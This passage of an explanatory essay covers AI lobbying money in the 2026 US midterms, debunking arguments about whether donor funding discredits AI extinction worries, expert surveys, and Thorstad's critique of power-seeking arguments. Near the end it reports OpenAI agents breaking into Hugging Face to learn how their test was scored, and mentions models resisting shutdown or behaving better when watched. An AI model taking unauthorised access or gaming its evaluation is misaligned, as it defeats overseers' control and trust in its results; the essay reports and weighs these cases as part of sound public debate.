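| Did AI and data centres affect your decision? | Voters, in exit polling | 56% "crucial" or "a major factor" |

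The first two questions sound alarming, but respondents can agree with them even if they think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might call that a moderate risk and might agree that AI "could" pose a threat. Forlini reports the *Politico* figure without the exact wording or dates, so it is hard to compare with other figures. She adds that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began attacking effective altruism, but Coxon resigned in the same weeks, so the attacks may not have caused the increase.

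Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before, but it still ranked 22nd, about level with crime. The 56% in the last row, which comes from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, need not contradict that ranking, because voters who rate one issue at a time can call many of them major. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for their effect on electricity bills, so the 56% would include voters who were concerned only about data centres.

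Democrats won the House in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents this partly as a defeat for the AI industry, but also mentions strong national headwinds. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, the network that favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Leading the Future had seemed far richer at the start of the year. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic, so the campaign for regulation relied heavily on money from a company subject to it.

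Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of the latter's races still undecided. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Both networks had largely stopped spending on contested races by the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by *The Intercept* that found contested races received only 5% of the networks' direct spending.

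Individual races are better evidence of whether supporting AI rules hurts a politician. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law, lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First had spent $15 million to help him. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress. Bores lost before the break-in and the other two won after it, but three races in three states aren't enough to show that the break-in caused the difference.

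Before the election, Sanders and Casar wanted their ban to be a top priority if Democrats won. Afterwards, Casar asked the new House majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised the companies many subpoenas. A committee can issue subpoenas on its own, but the ban would have to pass both chambers and then go to Trump for his signature. The bill expires with the old Congress in January 2027, so its sponsors would first have to reintroduce it.

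## Whether the history discredits the worry

David Sacks and several officials treated the history of who paid for AI safety as a reason to dismiss the danger. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. For AI it runs:

1. Belief in extreme AI risk spread because of donors, social networks and career incentives.
2. These would have spread the belief whether or not it was true.
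3. So the belief's spread is no evidence that it is true.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. It does not follow that the belief is false, though many people conclude this too. Inferring a belief's truth or falsity from its origin alone is the genetic fallacy. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, takes an example from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that the Greeks imagined gods with human bodies because they were human themselves, and that horses would paint gods like horses. This may explain the Greeks' belief, but the gods could still happen to look human.

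A belief's origins can still matter. Someone who picks a belief by tossing a coin has no justification for it, even if it is true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, says that a debunker has to show that some cause explains the belief and that this cause doesn't track the truth. The explanation must also rule out the possibility that good reasons led to the belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. Similarly, a grant may explain why somebody spent three years reading about AI without explaining what they concluded.

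Some critics of AI safety object to a concept more than to a belief. *Debunking Concepts* (Queloz 2023) argues that a history can discredit a concept by showing that the concept serves bad purposes, even if every claim people make with it is true. A critic might object to "existential risk" on these grounds, because it ranks lesser disasters below extinction. That is a reason to describe the future in other terms, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

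### What ten experts are worth

An example with invented numbers can show how much a funder's influence should change a reader's mind. Suppose you start with even odds that the risk is real. An expert who judges for herself has an 80% chance of warning you if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her warning is four times as likely if the risk is real, so it changes your odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an 80% probability that the risk is real.

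Suppose there is an even chance that the funders in her field hire only people who would warn you whatever the evidence. If the risk is real, the chance of a warning is now 90%, halfway between 80% and 100%. If it isn't, the chance is 60%, halfway between 20% and 100%. The ratio of these two chances is 1.5, so your belief rises only to 60%.

So you have lost most of your reason to believe without gaining a reason to disbelieve. Even if you were certain the funders hired only believers, the ratio would be 1 and you would stay at 50%. To go below 50%, you would need a reason to think warnings are more common when there is no danger.

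The funders' influence matters even more when many experts agree. In this table, a "suspect" network is one with a 50% chance of hiring only believers.

| Who warns you | Ratio | Your belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One independent expert | 4 | 80% |
| One expert from a suspect network | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten independent experts | about 1 million | over 99.99% |
| Ten experts from ten separate suspect networks | 58 | 98% |
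| Ten experts from one suspect network | 1.1 | 53% |

With separate networks, each warning multiplies the odds that the risk is real by 1.5. With a single network, all ten experts depend on the same funders. If those funders hire only believers, which has a 50% chance here, all ten will warn you whether or not the risk is real. If they don't, all ten will warn you about 11% of the time when the risk is real and almost never when it isn't. Overall, ten warnings are about 55% likely if the risk is real and 50% likely if it isn't, so they multiply the odds by only about 1.1. Ten experts from one network therefore count for less than one expert, because their unanimity suggests that the funders chose them for their views.

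In this model, one dissenter would prove that the funders don't hire only believers, which would make the other nine warnings strong evidence. Real funders favour some views without excluding all others, so the effects are less extreme. But interviews with safety researchers have found that they disagree with each other, and this should make outsiders trust them more.

Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, covers interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't a representative sample. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind,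 encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

### Did money spread the belief?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner offers a plausible mechanism for the first premise. Few organised groups form around dangers that seem decades away, so anyone willing to spend money on them can have an outsized influence on public debate. He applies this to accelerationism as well as longtermism. His account explains why these ideas got attention, but people can pay attention to an idea without believing it.

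Wiener, Turing and Good made the main arguments before any donor paid for them, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds without needing the donors' money. But these are a few people, and the premise is about how widely the belief spread. The views of AI researchers in general, most of whom have never worked in AI safety, are more useful evidence.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

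The exact percentages deserve little weight because answers in this survey depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116.

The larger worry is that the people who replied may not be representative. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15% of them. The group has ties to the AI safety community, so its critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the group paid participants, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it.

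Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Having thought so little about the question, they may have just repeated what they had heard in 2023, when extinction was often in the headlines. But the 2016 survey, which came before most of the publicity and funding, also found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

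To see how much response bias could matter, suppose that researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If they made up 40% of respondents, they would be about 18% of everyone contacted, which is still far too many people for a few donors to have trained or paid.

A University College London survey, in which researchers answered an open question about what worried them most about AI, seems to contradict this one. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of 3,718 answers named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Karanam coded most of the answers by hand, and AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%.

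Both results can be right, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud. Together they suggest that many AI researchers think extinction is possible but few make it their main concern. Money therefore better explains why some people made extinction risk their life's work than why thousands of others take it somewhat seriously.

Later surveys are harder to interpret. Smartmania reports that AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and found a median of 10% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. About a tenth of those contacted replied. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so the 2024 result may not be an increase. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% without more safeguards. However, they counted a loss of $100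 billion as catastrophic.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, published in November 2026, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. By then everyone had heard about both the break-in at Hugging Face and the campaign that followed, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

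### The danger that faded

If a network can spread a fear regardless of the evidence, its other fears should have lasted too. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they and their copies might consume all living things and leave only "grey goo". The Extropians admired Drexler, Bill Joy warned about this danger in *Wired* in 2000, and Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included it.

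The worry about grey goo never led to lasting policy. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that Drexler's machines couldn't work. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged them too remote to worry about, and recommended rules for ordinary nanoparticles instead. That year Drexler co-wrote a paper explaining that manufacturers would not need machines that could copy themselves and spread out of control.

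Nobody built Drexler's machines, while AI systems kept improving, which suggests that evidence affected which fears survived. But the large donors arrived after 2014, when fear of grey goo had already faded, so we are partly comparing a poor network with a rich one. Governments were also investing heavily in nanotechnology and had reasons to play down the danger. A better test came in 2015, when Open Philanthropy looked into the risks of Drexler's kind of manufacturing. By then it had plenty of money and many of the same advisers, yet it prioritized AI risk and not these risks. That is only one decision, but it doesn't fit the idea that these donors would pay to spread any frightening story.

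### The same test for the other sides

As Kahane notes, debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Investors and AI executives have paid for campaigns against AI rules, and they would profit from public confidence in AI whether or not it was safe. So if a campaign persuades people that the danger is imaginary, their agreement is not evidence that it is imaginary. But some sceptics, such as the philosopher John Searle, had no commercial motive. His argument that computers have no desires is neither better nor worse because investors later found it useful.

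AI ethics also has donors, conferences and careers that reward people for finding harm. The debunking argument is weaker against the field's best-known results because outsiders can check them. ProPublica released its data, and a critic found an error in it. Other researchers could photograph their own faces and test the products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. A funder's motives matter most when readers must take a claim on trust. They would matter more, for example, if a researcher known for work on bias said that machines will never escape human control, because an audit of face recognition can't show whether that is true.

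Srinivasan doubts that debunkers can usually establish their second premise without assuming what they want to prove. She imagines a critic who calls her feminism a product of left-wing indoctrination. She would answer that it rests on reflection about women's experiences, and the critic can dismiss this only by assuming that her reflection led her astray. A safety researcher who learned about AI on LessWrong can answer a charge of indoctrination in the same way, by saying that their views rest on the arguments they read there.

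Debunking a belief by pointing to its origins also risks undermining the debunker's own view. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) points out that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because somebody taught her so, which is no reason to doubt it. If a belief were suspect merely because it came from someone's education, we would also have to doubt that funding explains what people think, since that belief is more common in some university departments than in others.

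Both sides could more easily agree on evidence about whom a network hires. David Thorstad, a philosopher who disputes much of the case for existential risk from AI, used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which received money from Open Philanthropy. His employment there shows that the network has paid at least one critic, though not that critics get jobs as easily as believers.

### The power-seeking argument and the machines

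If we set aside who paid whom, we still have the arguments. One of the most important is that advanced AI systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its supporters often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

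Thorstad accepts that something can be useful without everyone pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Establishing the third claim requires showing that AI systems will lack such scruples almost entirely.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with a mathematical theorem in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room, where it can settle in one of two places. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and switching off is best in only two of them. In that sense, staying on is best under "most" rewards. The theorem extends this to larger problems, where actions that keep more options open are best under at least as many arrangements of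 the rewards as actions that keep fewer open.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over the world, and that the same counting can produce a reassuring answer. He replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a place the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten places to settle and the room still has two, the best outcome is in Dreamland for five-sixths of the arrangements of rewards. It would be foolish to conclude that most AI systems will choose to count sheep, because developers don't assign rewards at random. Similarly, he says he isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are far more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

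The old worry about badly specified goals is another argument for the third claim. In Stuart Russell's example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He argues that language models understand people too well for us to assume they would make such a mistake.

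This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because a model's answer to a question is poor evidence of what it will do when given a task. A month after the paper's date, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how their test was scored, though they could probably have explained why hacking is wrong. The incident supports the second claim, since the agents took access that nobody had given them. It is far from establishing the third, and it doesn't affect Thorstad's criticism of the theorem. But he has shown only that these arguments are incomplete, and someone may yet find a better argument or better evidence.

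In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. Nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead to it, such as whether models resist shutdown or behave better when they recognise a test. In the same report, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a deadly virus, since the work has many steps and one mistake in order or temperature can ruin it. His reasons are more useful than information about anybody's donors because they show what an AI system would have to be able to do.

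### Claims that outsiders can check

Tests like these will persuade outsiders only if someone independent can check them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers for evidence of such checks. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case results or results under deliberate attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

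Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie classified them alone. By his own calculation, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. He gives no comparable count for other machine learning papers, so the result doesn't show that alignment research is worse than the rest of the field. He plans a larger study of at least thirty papers with a second reader.

Navaie proposes a code for how researchers should document their claims so that others can inspect and challenge them. It has eight principles, including independent verification, and a scoring system that journals, funders and companies could use. The code would require stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, but it would not certify any AI system as safe. It has four levels of disclosure, because some results are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

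Independence is the most valuable part. In the invented example, a warning from one expert in a suspect network raises your belief from 50% to 60%. If an independent expert then examines the question and agrees, your belief rises to 86%. A second expert from the same network would add almost nothing. Independent checks will be hard to arrange while a few donors and the AI companies employ most of the people qualified to do them.

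Navaie writes mainly about claims that a system is safe, and says researchers should examine each one as though it were false. Claims that a system is dangerous need the same treatment, because a false alarm can also lead to a bad law.
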